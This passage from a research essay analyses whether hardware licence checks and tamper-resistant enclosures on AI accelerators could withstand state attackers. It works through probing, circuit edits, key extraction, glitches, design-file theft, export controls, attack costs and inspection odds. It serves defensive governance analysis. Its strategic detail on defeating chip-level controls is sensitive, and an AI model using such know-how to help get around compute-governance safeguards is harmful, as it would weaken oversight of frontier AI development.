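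A separate guarantee processor would save time because it and its enclosure could be fitted to existing accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer begins work.

### Cooling and links through the enclosure

Reuel and colleagues point out that a sealed enclosure should have as few openings as possible, but an AI accelerator needs heat and enormous amounts of data to pass through the enclosure's walls. Petrie and Aarne put Nvidia's B200 at up to 1,200 W per chip.

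One option is to put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler. A simple formula gives the temperature difference across the layer:

ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

Here P is the heat flow, t is the layer's thickness, k is its thermal conductivity and A is its area. If 1,200 W passed through a plastic film 0.1 mm thick and 1,600 mm² in area, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 W/(m·K), the temperature difference would be 375 °C and the chip would overheat immediately. The same thickness of silicon would add less than 1 °C. A sensor for this position would therefore have to consist mainly of silicon and metal, like the copper wire that Miki and colleagues buried in the back of a die.

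The other option is to put the cooler inside the enclosure. Air or liquid then has to pass through the wall, which gives an attacker a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that blocks any straight path, or keeping liquid in a closed loop that releases its heat at the wall.

A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, keeps more of the fastest links inside, where they don't need encryption. But one failed part can then put the whole rack out of use, because opening the enclosure for repairs would weaken its security. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, a rack of 72 would have a 97.5% chance of at least one failure within a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators. They also warn that an attacker who got into a large enclosure would gain access to every accelerator in it.

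### How strong enclosures are

There is little public evidence about how well the best enclosures work. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but can't estimate the cost per device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that physical defences are much harder to verify formally, and that existing ones may not be good enough for important international agreements.

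Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. An imperfect enclosure would still be useful together with a leading-edge die. An attacker would have to open it before using an ion or electron beam on the chip, and by then the enclosure's tamper response, if it worked, would have erased any key in battery-backed memory. The enclosure would add less protection for a key in fuses unless its response also destroyed the fuses or the die.

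Premise 1 therefore depends on where the designer puts each part. It is most plausible if the check runs in fixed logic, the counter is on the die, and the feature doesn't rely on outside clocks or unprotected data. The table assumes a less careful design, in which the firmware and clock are in separate chips.

| Component | Property needed | Smaller transistors | Dense metal stack | Backside power | Hybrid bonding |
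|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device key stored in fuses | Secrecy | Little help, as fuses may not shrink | Little help with power off | Little help with power off | Little help with power off |
| Device key in use | Secrecy | Weaker, overlapping signals | Hinders access from the front | Blocks light from the back | Strong if the key stays in the lower die |
| Public key and identity number | Integrity | Little help if stored in fuses | Hinders edits from the front | Hinders edits from the back | Hinders edits in the lower die |
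| Checking logic and "valid" wire | Integrity | Hinders precise edits | Strong if the wire stays in low layers | Hinders edits from the back, may ease them from the front | Strong unless "valid" crosses to the upper die |
| Firmware in a separate chip | Integrity | None | None | None | None |
| Clock in a separate chip | Integrity | None | None | None | None |
| Links to memory and other chips | Secrecy and integrity | None | None | None | Helps only if the other chip is in the same stack |

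## What a state laboratory can take from chip makers' own debugging

Premise 3 is that a state cannot obtain the means the chip maker has, such as instruments, design data and practical experience. Some of these are much easier to obtain than others.

### Why makers need to see inside their chips

The main argument against the premise is commercial. A factory can't sell a new process until most of the chips on each wafer work, and engineers raise that share by finding why the others fail. Many of the faults are inside the new structures, so a maker that covers its transistors with metal also has to develop a way to examine transistors under metal. Once that method exists, the same physics will work in a state laboratory.

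In *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, Kirby and Gu argue that firms which design chips but own no factories also need fast failure analysis, so that they can get their suppliers to correct faults. Kirby and Gu work for Thermo Fisher, which would like to sell to these firms, but the demand is real. Nvidia, which has no factories, says it has its own failure-analysis laboratory, with laser probing, thermography, X-ray imaging and nanoprobing, in which fine needles touch individual transistors or wires. Such instruments become harder to keep from a government as more companies need them.

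### Intel's hidden bugs

Intel ran something close to a public test of this argument. Before using PowerVia in products, it built a test chip called Blue Sky Creek, based on a processor core from its PC range. According to Intel, the designers hid errors in the chip without telling the validation engineers, who found them. Ben Sell said debugging was probably the hardest part of PowerVia to work out, and that Intel had to redevelop many of its techniques.

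The result is evidence against the idea that metal on both sides of the transistors hides a circuit from everyone. It is weaker evidence about the newest chips, because Blue Sky Creek combined PowerVia with the FinFETs of Intel 4. Intel doesn't say how many errors there were, which methods worked or how long the search took, beyond claiming "acceptable debug times" in its technical paper. The engineers may have found some of the errors with ordinary test programs, without probing any transistors.

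They were also searching under better conditions than an attacker would have, because they knew what every part of the chip was supposed to do, even though they didn't know where the errors were. An attacker who wants to defeat a licence check knows what to look for but has no plan of the chip.

Intel has since extended its methods to gate-all-around transistors. In 2025, Senger and colleagues presented a procedure that combines newer probing technology, better specimen preparation and improved electrical diagnosis. All 24 authors work at Intel's site in Hillsboro, Oregon, and their number suggests that the work took a lot of effort. Their summary gives no success rates, though 18A's volume production suggests that the procedure works.

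TSMC also started early. The poster by Ke and colleagues on electron-beam probing of an A16 device dates from about a year before volume production was planned to start. One of its three authors works for Thermo Fisher, so a company that sells instruments to many customers was gaining experience with A16 before the chips were on sale.

### Finding faults by calculation

One weakness of the commercial argument is that chip makers don't find every fault by looking at it. In scan diagnosis, a tester loads a known pattern into the chip's scan chains, lets the logic run briefly and reads out the result. Software compares the result with a simulation and lists the gates whose failure would explain any difference, so engineers have only a few places to examine. Siemens' *Scan diagnosis* says that backside power is making the technique essential. Siemens sells the software, but the claim fits what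 the chip makers report about losing their optical view.

If backside metal leads makers to rely more on calculation, their success in debugging helps an attacker less than the argument assumes. Scan diagnosis needs the netlist and the test patterns, and the chip's buyer receives neither. Even direct observation of the chip may depend on the maker's data. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* describes thermography on a 2 nm chip with backside power, which needed a customised test pattern and a tester docked directly to the instrument.

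Calculation alone is rarely enough, however. Makers usually want to see the physical cause of a fault, which requires cutting the chip at exactly the right transistor. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells nanoprobers, reports in *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* that on the most advanced chips this step succeeds less than 5% of the time without nanoprobing and more than 90% of the time with it. If these figures are even roughly right, makers still depend heavily on instruments and will keep paying for better ones.

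### What the maker has and an outsider lacks

A defender of premise 3 can accept that the instruments exist and reply that they are of little use without the maker's other advantages.

A chip maker's layout files show which wire carries which signal and what lies above and below it. Test modes let engineers stop the chip, repeat one operation indefinitely or read out registers through the package. Makers also have samples that are never sold, such as unfinished wafers whose transistors are still uncovered and test structures with a known fault.

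Knowing the expected signal may be the most valuable of these advantages. An engineer can simulate what a wire should do and compare the reading with the prediction. A blurred or noisy reading is often good enough to choose between two predicted waveforms, even if nobody could interpret it without them. An attacker trying to read an unknown key has no such prediction for the key itself.

Modern test systems are complicated even for their owners. In its 2023 roadmap, ASM International warns that compressing test patterns can make diagnosis less accurate. It also says that a widely discussed Siemens design for distributing test data prevents engineers from looping or changing patterns on the fly, which optical methods often require. At a 2024 user-group meeting, also reported by ASM International, one participant said that increasingly complex test data was difficult to deliver to the laboratory.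 An outsider who stole the data might therefore struggle to use it without help.

### Choosing where to drill

*Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026), presented on 6 October, shows how much design data matters on chips with backside power. DFT stands for "design for test", the circuits that designers add for testing the chip. An electron beam needs a direct line of sight to the wire it reads, so engineers must find places where an ion beam can open a hole through the front wiring to a useful signal. The researchers use test data and simulation to choose the best places.

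The need for a line of sight seems to contradict Kirby and Gu, who write that an electron beam can pass through metal wiring to reach the transistors. A beam with enough energy can penetrate some metal, and a few techniques use this to find defects, but not to read voltages.

Design data helps because the same information often appears in several places. A simplified calculation shows how much a choice of wires could matter to someone trying to read a 128-bit key. Suppose that a hole can safely reach one wire in ten, and that the attacker knows of only one wire for each bit. The attacker would read about 13 bits and have to guess the other 115, which is hopeless. If the attacker knew of ten wires from which each bit could be worked out, the chance of reaching at least one would be

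1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The attacker would then read about 83 bits and have 45 left to guess. A computer trying a billion combinations a second would finish in about ten hours. The figures are invented, real wires don't become accessible independently of one another, and the attacker would have to make dozens of holes without stopping the chip. But attackers with the same instrument could succeed or fail depending on how well they understood the circuit.

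Without the maker's data, an attacker could still learn much of this by imaging the chip. The layout would show where the gaps above a wire are, and an accurate netlist would show which other wires carry related information. The netlist would also include the test circuits, though not necessarily the commands or passwords that activate them. The attacker would have to do this work before drilling the first hole, and errors in the netlist would waste chips.

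Some debugging aids remain in the finished product. According to Electronics360, designers are responding to backside power by adding test access points, scan chains and sections that engineers can switch on and off from outside. Switchable power could help an attacker find a circuit, much as separate supply lines helped Saß and colleagues narrow their search. Makers can lock scan chains before selling a chip. If they don't lock them properly, an attacker may be able to read registers through the package without an electron beam, in which case premise 1 fails.

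### What the attacker has and the maker lacks

Failure analysts must be prepared to find a fault anywhere among billions of transistors, and the next faulty chip may have a different fault. An attacker needs to understand only one small circuit and can reuse a map of it on every chip of that design.

An attacker may also be able to tolerate a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a factory. An engineer may have only one specimen of a rare fault. If a state has many copies of a chip and needs to succeed with only one, the number of attempts it must plan for is

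n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and c is the desired chance of at least one success.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chips needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the same power wire blocks the target on every chip, more chips won't help. The calculation also assumes that any chip will do, for example because all of them share a secret or because the attacker wants to impersonate any genuine chip. An attacker who needs the key from one particular accelerator gets one attempt.

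A state can also replace some of the missing predictions with experiments. If it can obtain a valid licence, it can run the chip with and without the licence and compare the recordings. This could help locate the circuit that checks the licence without any design files. The comparison wouldn't reveal a key that stayed the same in both runs.

Stealing the design files would remove more of the maker's advantage than any experiment. A complete set would save the attacker months of imaging and contain none of the errors that imaging introduces. The designer sends the layout to the factory, and laboratories need test data to diagnose faults, so several organisations may hold useful parts of the set. A 3 nm process makes the chip harder to image but doesn't protect the files. Premise 3 therefore depends partly on the computer security and staff of every company that handles the design.

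### A few days with ordinary tools

Asadizanjani (2024) makes the boldest claim about outsiders in *Electron Beam Probing (EBP)*. He directs a hardware-security laboratory at the University of Florida and helped develop the exposed-area measure. He writes that an attacker could extract data from chips below 7 nm "in less than a few days" using traditional failure-analysis tools to prepare the specimen and a scanning electron microscope with electrical connections into its chamber. He adds that the preparation has little effect on how the circuit works, and that the beam can read both memory cells and metal wires.

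Parts of the claim are well supported. Intel's engineers have read working FinFETs with an electron beam, and Amini and colleagues did similar work on an older chip at a university. The beam's resolution is also much better than that of light, although estimates vary. Asadizanjani says it is 20 times better, and Kirby and Gu say 10. Amini and colleagues reported a 35 nm region, which would make it less than five times better than the best infrared spot. Any of these would be a large improvement, but only the higher figures would clearly separate neighbouring fins.

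The time estimate is much harder to accept. Asadizanjani doesn't describe a measured attack in which an outsider recovered a secret from an unfamiliar chip in that time. The estimate apparently covers preparing the chip and reading the data, but not finding the target. That could take months if the attacker first had to image the die and recover a netlist.

The preparation he describes, removing the bulk silicon and exposing the insulating trenches between the transistors, is also for a conventional chip. His article's title refers to chips with backside power, but those have metal to get through instead, which may take much longer.

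Chip makers report more trouble with the method than he does. Instrument makers seem to have dealt with one of the problems that ASM International listed in 2023, the lack of a way to dock the chip to a tester. Kirby and Gu show a prober with a test head attached to its chamber, so that the chip can run while the beam reads it. Preparing the specimen and cooling it in a vacuum remain difficult.

These accounts may describe different stages of the same work. A laboratory that had already mapped the chip, practised the preparation and built a suitable holder might well read another copy in a few days, but its first success would take far longer. In 2023, Sell described a couple of years' progress in developing ways to debug PowerVia, even though Intel's engineers had the complete design. A state's first attack on an unfamiliar accelerator with backside power could reasonably take months or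 years, and there is no published case on which to base a better estimate.

### Who sells the instruments

A state would not have to build most of its laboratory from scratch. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor electrical and physical failure analysis of advanced logic devices*, on the company's Chinese website, presents electron-beam and optical probers, a nanoprober, a thermal camera system and ion-beam machines for removing layers. The page shows that the company markets these tools in China, though not that every customer there can get a licence to buy them.

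Other suppliers, service companies and specialists make up a fairly open market. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025) lists failure-analysis providers and the exhibitors at the field's main conference. More than 100 people attended that conference's session on nanoprobing, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026). The session began with a supplier's overview of the challenges posed by gate-all-around transistors and backside power. Companies keep their detailed methods secret, but a competent laboratory can learn from such meetings which approaches are worth pursuing.

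In a 2016 guest editorial in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, an author at the Technical University of Berlin thought that less wealthy hackers wouldn't spend millions of dollars on the latest tools but might rent time at a commercial laboratory or use a university's equipment. He wrote that his own university watched closely who operated its machines.

The editorial also shows how quickly a judgement based on existing instruments can go out of date. It estimated that conventional optical microscopes threatened chips made on processes of 120 nm or larger, and that the move to between 90 and 22 nm seemed to offer some protection, but warned that newer tools could change this. A year later, Tajik and others used a laser to extract protected data from a 28 nm chip.

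### Export controls

The United States restricts exports of some tools used to copy chip designs. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* added scanning electron microscopes designed to image chips to the list of goods that need an export licence. It also added software that aligns images of a chip's layers and turns them into a layout or netlist. The Bureau says these tools help people reverse-engineer chips, and it wants to protect innovation in the United States and other supplier countries.

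The first entry covers a microscope only if it meets seven technical conditions. For example, it must be able to store images of more than 200 million pixels, enough to cover a square about 57 µm wide at 4 nm per pixel. The entry excludes microscopes designed to accept the standard wafer carriers that factories use, presumably to avoid restricting ordinary production equipment.

Exports to all countries need a licence, except those that have adopted equivalent controls. The Bureau expects to approve applications for close partners and to refuse those for a group of countries that includes China and Russia. It decides the rest case by case.

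The two entries name the tools for recovering a design but not those for reading or altering a running chip.

| Equipment | Use to an attacker | Named in the two 2024 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope for imaging chips | Recovering the layout | Yes, if it meets all seven conditions |
| Software for extracting layouts | Recovering the netlist | Yes |
| Electron-beam prober | Reading voltages in a running chip | No |
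| Optical prober | Reading transistor activity through bare silicon | No |
| Nanoprober | Measuring exposed transistors | No |
| Focused ion beam | Making access holes and edits | No |

Selling an instrument marked "no" in the table may still require a licence, because other American rules restrict particular buyers and uses. Probers also once had their own entry. *3B Test, Inspection and Production Equipment*, from Britain's 1994 control list, covered certain electron-beam and laser systems for reading powered-up chips without touching them. The comparable American entry now deals with microwave circuits and the inspection of masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography.

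Controlling purpose-built probers might not be enough. If Asadizanjani is right that a suitably connected electron microscope can do the same job, a state could adapt a general-purpose one. The result would probably be slower and less reliable than a commercial prober, but that matters less to a laboratory with one target than to a factory with a production schedule.

### States with their own factories

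A state whose companies make advanced chips already needs failure analysis. Its factories would have bought the instruments, developed substitutes or accepted poor yields, and some of its engineers would know how to use such equipment. Export controls on probers would do little to stop such a state from attacking chips similar to those it already makes.

A country that makes only FinFETs with power wiring on the front has experience relevant to most accelerators in use today, but it has no production line on which to practise opening backside power metal. It would have to buy processors made on Intel's 18A process, or similar products, and learn from those. If foreign suppliers also refused to sell it their newest probers, it might fall several years behind Intel or TSMC in examining such chips.

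Controls on manufacturing equipment could lengthen that delay indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended American restrictions to impair certain countries' production of advanced chips. A country that can't make chips with backside power has less commercial reason to develop ways of debugging them. Even without a commercial reason, a government could fund the work to defeat a governance feature. Accelerators also stay in service for years, so the delay might end while the chips are still in use.

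## Prevention or price: the cost for one chip and for thousands

Premise 4 is that an attacker must repeat the effort for every chip. Whether it holds depends on how much of the work carries over from one chip to the next. Smart-card evaluators have a method for scoring this.

### How evaluators score an attack

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes rules for rating attacks on certified smart cards. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), an evaluator gives an attack points for six factors:

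- **Time:** how long the attack takes, from under an hour to over four months.
- **Expertise:** whether it needs a layman, a trained operator, an expert, or experts in several fields.
- **Knowledge:** how closely the maker guards the information that the attacker needs.
- **Access:** how many copies of the product the attacker uses.
- **Equipment:** mainly its purchase price, with anything over €200,000 in the "bespoke" category.
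- **Open samples:** whether the attacker needs special copies with known secrets or with some protections switched off.

The evaluator scores the attack in two phases and adds the results. "Identification" covers devising the attack and making it work once. "Exploitation" covers repeating it on another copy, using the instructions written the first time. If the easiest attack scores 31 or more, the product counts as resistant to attackers with "high" potential, the top band.

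The table applies these points to two imagined attacks on the licensed chip. In both, the attacker has no inside information, and the first success takes more than a month, experts in different fields, several expensive instruments and between 30 and 99 chips. One attacker then edits each further chip with an ion beam in less than a week, while the other has found a secret that unlocks every chip.

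| Factor | First success | Repeating an edit | Reusing a shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Open samples | 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Total | 21 | 14 | 0 |

The edit scores 35 in total, which leaves the chip in the top band. Extracting the shared secret scores only 21, even though the first success was equally difficult, because ENISA generally gives no points for exploitation once an attacker has a master key common to all copies. That is two bands lower, or one if the evaluator applies a separate rule that attacks needing bespoke equipment should rate at least "moderate".

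The scores are less useful for judging whether a chip could withstand an attack by a state. A €300,000 microscope and a €10 million prober score the same, as do five months of work and two years. The exploitation score covers repeating the attack on one more copy of the chip, not on ten thousand. Evaluators also rarely spend more than three months attacking a product, so they have to extrapolate to longer attacks.

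Under the rules, an attack counts as impractical if repeating it takes 500 or more copies of a mass-produced card. At $30,000 each, 500 accelerators would cost $15 million. A state could easily afford that, though it would also have to get hold of the accelerators.

### What ten thousand edits would cost

A simple formula gives the added cost of each usable chip, beyond the price of the chip itself:

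added cost = F/N + c/y + P(1 − y)/y

F is the one-time cost of developing the attack, including imaging the die and learning to make the edit. N is the number of usable chips the attacker wants, c is the laboratory cost of each attempt, P is the price of a chip, and y is the fraction of chips that work properly after the edit. On average, the attacker needs 1/y attempts for each usable chip, and all but one of those attempts waste a chip.

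Suppose F is $50 million, c is $50,000, P is $30,000, y is 0.5 and the attacker wants 10,000 chips. These values are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones for a leading-edge accelerator.

$5,000 + $100,000 + $30,000 = $135,000

Each usable chip costs the attacker $165,000, including its purchase price, which is 5.5 times as much as an ordinary one. In total, the attacker spends $1.35 billion more than the 10,000 chips would normally cost.

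Time may be a greater obstacle than money. If each attempt occupies an instrument for three days, 20,000 attempts take about 164 years of instrument time. A laboratory with 20 instruments would need more than eight years. To finish in one year, it would need about 164 instruments running day and night. If each instrument needed an operator at all times and operators worked 40 hours a week, it would also need nearly 700 operators. ENISA notes that only a small number of experienced people can operate such equipment efficiently.

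If one extracted secret unlocks all 10,000 chips, the attacker pays only the first term of the formula, or $5,000 per chip. The attacker doesn't have to queue for the instruments and loses no further chips.

### Which conclusions survive other assumptions

The next table varies the survival rate and the one-time cost, and keeps the other values the same.

| Attack on 10,000 chips | Added cost per chip, F = $10 million | F = $50 million | F = $500 million | Machine-years |
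|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, y = 0.9 | $59,900 | $63,900 | $108,900 | 91 |
| Edit, y = 0.5 | $131,000 | $135,000 | $180,000 | 164 |
| Edit, y = 0.2 | $371,000 | $375,000 | $420,000 | 411 |
| Edit, y = 0.05 | $1,571,000 | $1,575,000 | $1,620,000 | 1,644 |
| Shared secret | $1,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | None after the first success |

A shared secret is cheaper than editing in every case in the table. Even a secret that cost $500 million to extract would add less per chip than the cheapest edits. But the advantage of a shared secret depends on volume. For 100 chips, with F at $50 million and y at 0.5, editing adds $630,000 per chip and a shared secret adds $500,000. The figures are this close because the one-time cost makes up most of each.

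Editing is less certain to be expensive. The assumed laboratory cost is about $700 an hour. An instrument that cost $5 million and lasted five years would account for only about $8,000 of each $50,000 attempt, so most of the rest is labour and preparation. A state could reduce those costs by making the work routine. If c fell to $5,000 and y rose to 0.9, editing would add about $13,900 per chip, less than half the chip's price.

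But a survival rate of 0.9 would be remarkable, because y excludes chips that fail after a month at full load. At a survival rate of 0.05, editing adds more than 50 times the price of the chip. The formula doesn't determine which rate is realistic, but it implies that an assessor should ask about survival before asking whether an edit is possible.

### Making each chip need many edits

A designer can lower the survival rate by making the attacker edit each chip in many places. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the die. Each block checks licences independently and controls a piece of logic that the chip needs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a block would take fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100.

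If each edit succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that a chip survives k edits is

y = q^k

| Edits per chip | Survival rate if each edit succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

For half the chips to survive 1,000 edits, each edit would have to succeed 99.93% of the time. At an hour per edit, each chip would take six weeks. Requiring 1,000 edits would protect the chip far more than another step down in transistor size, and it would work on an older process too.

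The calculation assumes that the attacker must bypass each block separately. A forged licence, or a design mistake copied into every block, could open them all. An attacker willing to accept half of the chip's computing power might also edit only half of the blocks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore recommends checking the layout to ensure that every path for computation or data passes through several blocks. It also suggests that some blocks should not rely on cryptography. The licensing authority's private key is a shared secret even though no chip contains it, and the paper acknowledges that the scheme depends on how securely the authority manages its keys.

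Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against voltage glitches and power analysis, which infers secrets from a chip's power consumption. Power analysis seems less serious for a block that only checks signatures, since its public key is not secret. Glitches are more worrying because a disturbance in the supply voltage can reach many blocks at once, although the attack would have to succeed against nearly all of them.

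### Unique keys and revocation

If every accelerator has its own device key, an attacker has to extract each key separately, but may not need the chip afterwards. If half the attempts succeed and every attempt destroys a chip, each key costs

F/N + (c + P)/y = $5,000 + $160,000 = $165,000

This uses the same illustrative values, with c now the cost of an attempt to read a key.

A maker may calculate each chip's unique key from a master secret and the chip's serial number, in which case anyone who steals the master secret can calculate all the keys. If each device instead generates its key entirely internally, the maker never has the keys and thieves cannot steal them from it. ENISA gives its strongest classification for known-secret samples to secrets that the maker has no means of knowing, such as these keys.

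With unique keys, the licensing authority can also revoke one key without cutting off every other customer. In ENISA's example, an online system deactivates a card with its own key within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week to extract the key is of no practical use. If the card held a key for the whole system, even a year-long attack could be worthwhile.

Two parts of this example do not carry over to AI chips. A cardholder reports a lost card, but the owner of an accelerator may be the attacker, so the authority would have to detect the theft some other way, for instance by noticing the same key in use in two places. Revocation also works only if the attacker still needs something from the authority. A chip with its "valid" wire fixed in place no longer needs licences, so withholding them has no effect. Revocation would still matter if the chip needed its device key to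 receive encrypted AI models or to take part in an inspected cluster.

### Detection

Editing thousands of chips is hard to hide from inspectors. If a fraction f of an owner's chips are altered and inspectors examine m of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If 10,000 of 100,000 chips have been altered, inspectors who examine 30 at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Even if they had to destroy the 30 chips to examine them, the chips would cost $900,000, much less than the attacker had spent. The attacker would also have to account for the 10,000 chips lost in failed edits. If the owner has altered only one chip, the inspectors' chance of finding it is 0.03%.

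The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose any chip and recognise a tiny edit, so it doesn't apply to smuggled chips they can't find. Detection also doesn't stop a state that is willing to be caught. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats a government that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession as its more ambitious threat. Other governments would know about the breach but would still have to decide what to do.

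### When one altered chip is enough

Premise 4 fails if success on a single chip gives the attacker everything they want, for example when the target is a shared secret or an encrypted AI model. An attacker who extracts the model through one compromised accelerator can run it on unrestricted hardware, even if the accelerator's key is later revoked.

A single chip may also be enough if the others rely on it. Suppose one network controller reports how much computing a cluster has done. An attacker who altered that controller could falsify the report for every accelerator behind it. N in the formula would be the number of accelerators, but the attacker would have to edit only one chip.

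Finally, work inside one chip can reveal a weakness that the attacker can exploit from outside, in which case only the research requires the expensive instruments. ENISA assumes that the first attack produces a script specifying exactly when and where to disturb a chip, so later attackers don't have to search. Suppose the attacker finds a voltage glitch that makes the licence check accept anything, and that applying it permanently costs $500 per chip and succeeds 99% of the time. The added cost for 10,000 chips would then fall to about $5,800 each. At an hour per attempt, one machine could finish in 14 months.

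Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat through supply-chain sabotage than through physical attacks on finished chips. A backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging would be in every copy from the start. Arranging this might cost far more than $50 million, but the cost would be spread over the whole production run.

### Which attackers the price deters

Ansari divides attackers into three classes. Commercial firms that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware. Well-funded non-state groups can also use glitches and power analysis, and attack some chips physically. States with failure-analysis laboratories can edit circuits, probe them and reverse-engineer whole designs. RAND, an American research organisation, uses a scale of five "operational capacities" for attackers who try to steal AI developers' algorithmic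 insights.

The same price affects these classes differently. A firm that could pay a $10,000 licence fee has no reason to spend $135,000 to avoid it. A state that cannot get a licence at any price will instead compare the cost of editing with the cost of smuggling unrestricted chips, making its own, or doing without.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats a secret non-state project with $1 billion as the main threat. The table compares how many usable chips such a project could obtain with how many a state could obtain for $10 billion. It uses the original illustrative values and includes the cost of buying the chips.

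| Budget | Editing each chip | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5,900 | 31,700 |
| $10 billion | 62,000 | 332,000 |

O'Gara and colleagues gave the example of a frontier developer that used more than 100,000 H100s, and clusters have grown since. On these figures, the $1 billion project would fall well short of that number, whether by editing or with a shared secret. The state would also fall short by editing but could exceed it with a shared secret.

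Ansari goes further and calls it economically implausible for even highly capable attackers to edit or probe thousands of chips individually, but gives no cost estimate. The illustrative figures support a weaker claim. A state that already spends billions on data centres could find $1.35 billion, but it would have more trouble assembling 164 suitable instruments and the people to run them, especially in secret.

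### Could hardware keep out a state?

Published positions on state attackers range from cautious to very ambitious. RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, by Kulp and others, is a cautious one. As Ansari quotes it, the security features of existing accelerators "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", because their designers had shared cloud computers in mind. Kulp and others call for more research into keeping hardware-enabled mechanisms secure when an adversary has the hardware, but they leave open whether better hardware could withstand a state.

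Ansari accepts that a state can defeat individual chips, and argues that hardware should instead make cheating more expensive than compliance for firms and non-state groups, and leave evidence if a state tampers with it. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear material through records and inspections rather than relying on unbreakable containers. This standard fits the cost calculations well, since large-scale editing leaves many altered chips to find. But it requires inspectors with access to the chips and governments prepared to act on what the inspectors find.

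The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* is the most ambitious. It proposes open-source, auditable mechanisms that would resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries", though this is a design goal rather than a test result. In later work on the same proposal, Petrie and Aarne thought that states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. According to Ansari, the proposal's developers also say that high physical security could take several years to achieve.

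These positions are close, since someone can believe that a state could open one sealed device but not ten thousand in time to matter. The disagreement is over whether a governance agreement can still work after a state opens one device. It can if opening the device gives access only to that device's computing power, but not if the device holds a shared secret or a copy of a dangerous model.

Better evidence would come from an independent team that attacked a realistic prototype and published its costs for the first device and the next fifty. A demonstration on a single device would be much weaker evidence, because it would not show the survival rate or the cost of repeating the attack.

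### How long a delay has to last

For smart cards, ENISA suggests a cautious general limit of three to five years, and an attack that takes longer is no longer practical. Manufacturers normally replace a generation of cards in that time and may also change system-wide keys. There does not seem to be an agreed limit for AI chips, and a suitable one depends on what the attacker wants to do with them.

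An attacker who wants to compete with leading AI developers loses a great deal by waiting. O'Gara and colleagues say the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade. If that continues, a fixed number of chips will provide a rapidly shrinking share of the computing power the leaders use.

| Delay | Share of frontier computing, relative to no delay |
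|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/2 |
| 1 year | 1/4 |
| 2 years | 1/16 |
| 3 years | 1/64 |

For this attacker, a two-year delay is nearly as good as prevention.

Delay is less effective against an attacker who wants a specific capability, such as a model that can help design a weapon. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls after someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more actors have an incentive to acquire the capability. Old chips can therefore become more useful for a fixed purpose even as they fall behind the frontier.

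Reducing the number of chips required also reduces the time attackers need on the instruments. With 20 instruments and the original assumptions, a laboratory produces about 1,200 usable chips a year and needs over eight years to reach 10,000. If better algorithms halve the number of chips needed each year, then after two years the attacker needs only about 2,500 and already has about 2,400. The protection would then delay the attacker by about two years instead of eight, plus the time taken to achieve the first success.

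Delay still has value in that case, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare defences. But it is worth less once the attacker could get the same capability from unrestricted chips, because protecting the governed chips beyond that point would do little to stop the attacker from getting it.

The required delay also depends on the other safeguards. If inspectors visit every three months and governments need another six months to respond, a licence check that holds for a year may be enough. Without other safeguards, the check has to hold for as long as the chip is worth using. New designs can renew the delay, because the attacker has to update the map and practise the edit again, but chips the attacker already has stay as vulnerable as before.
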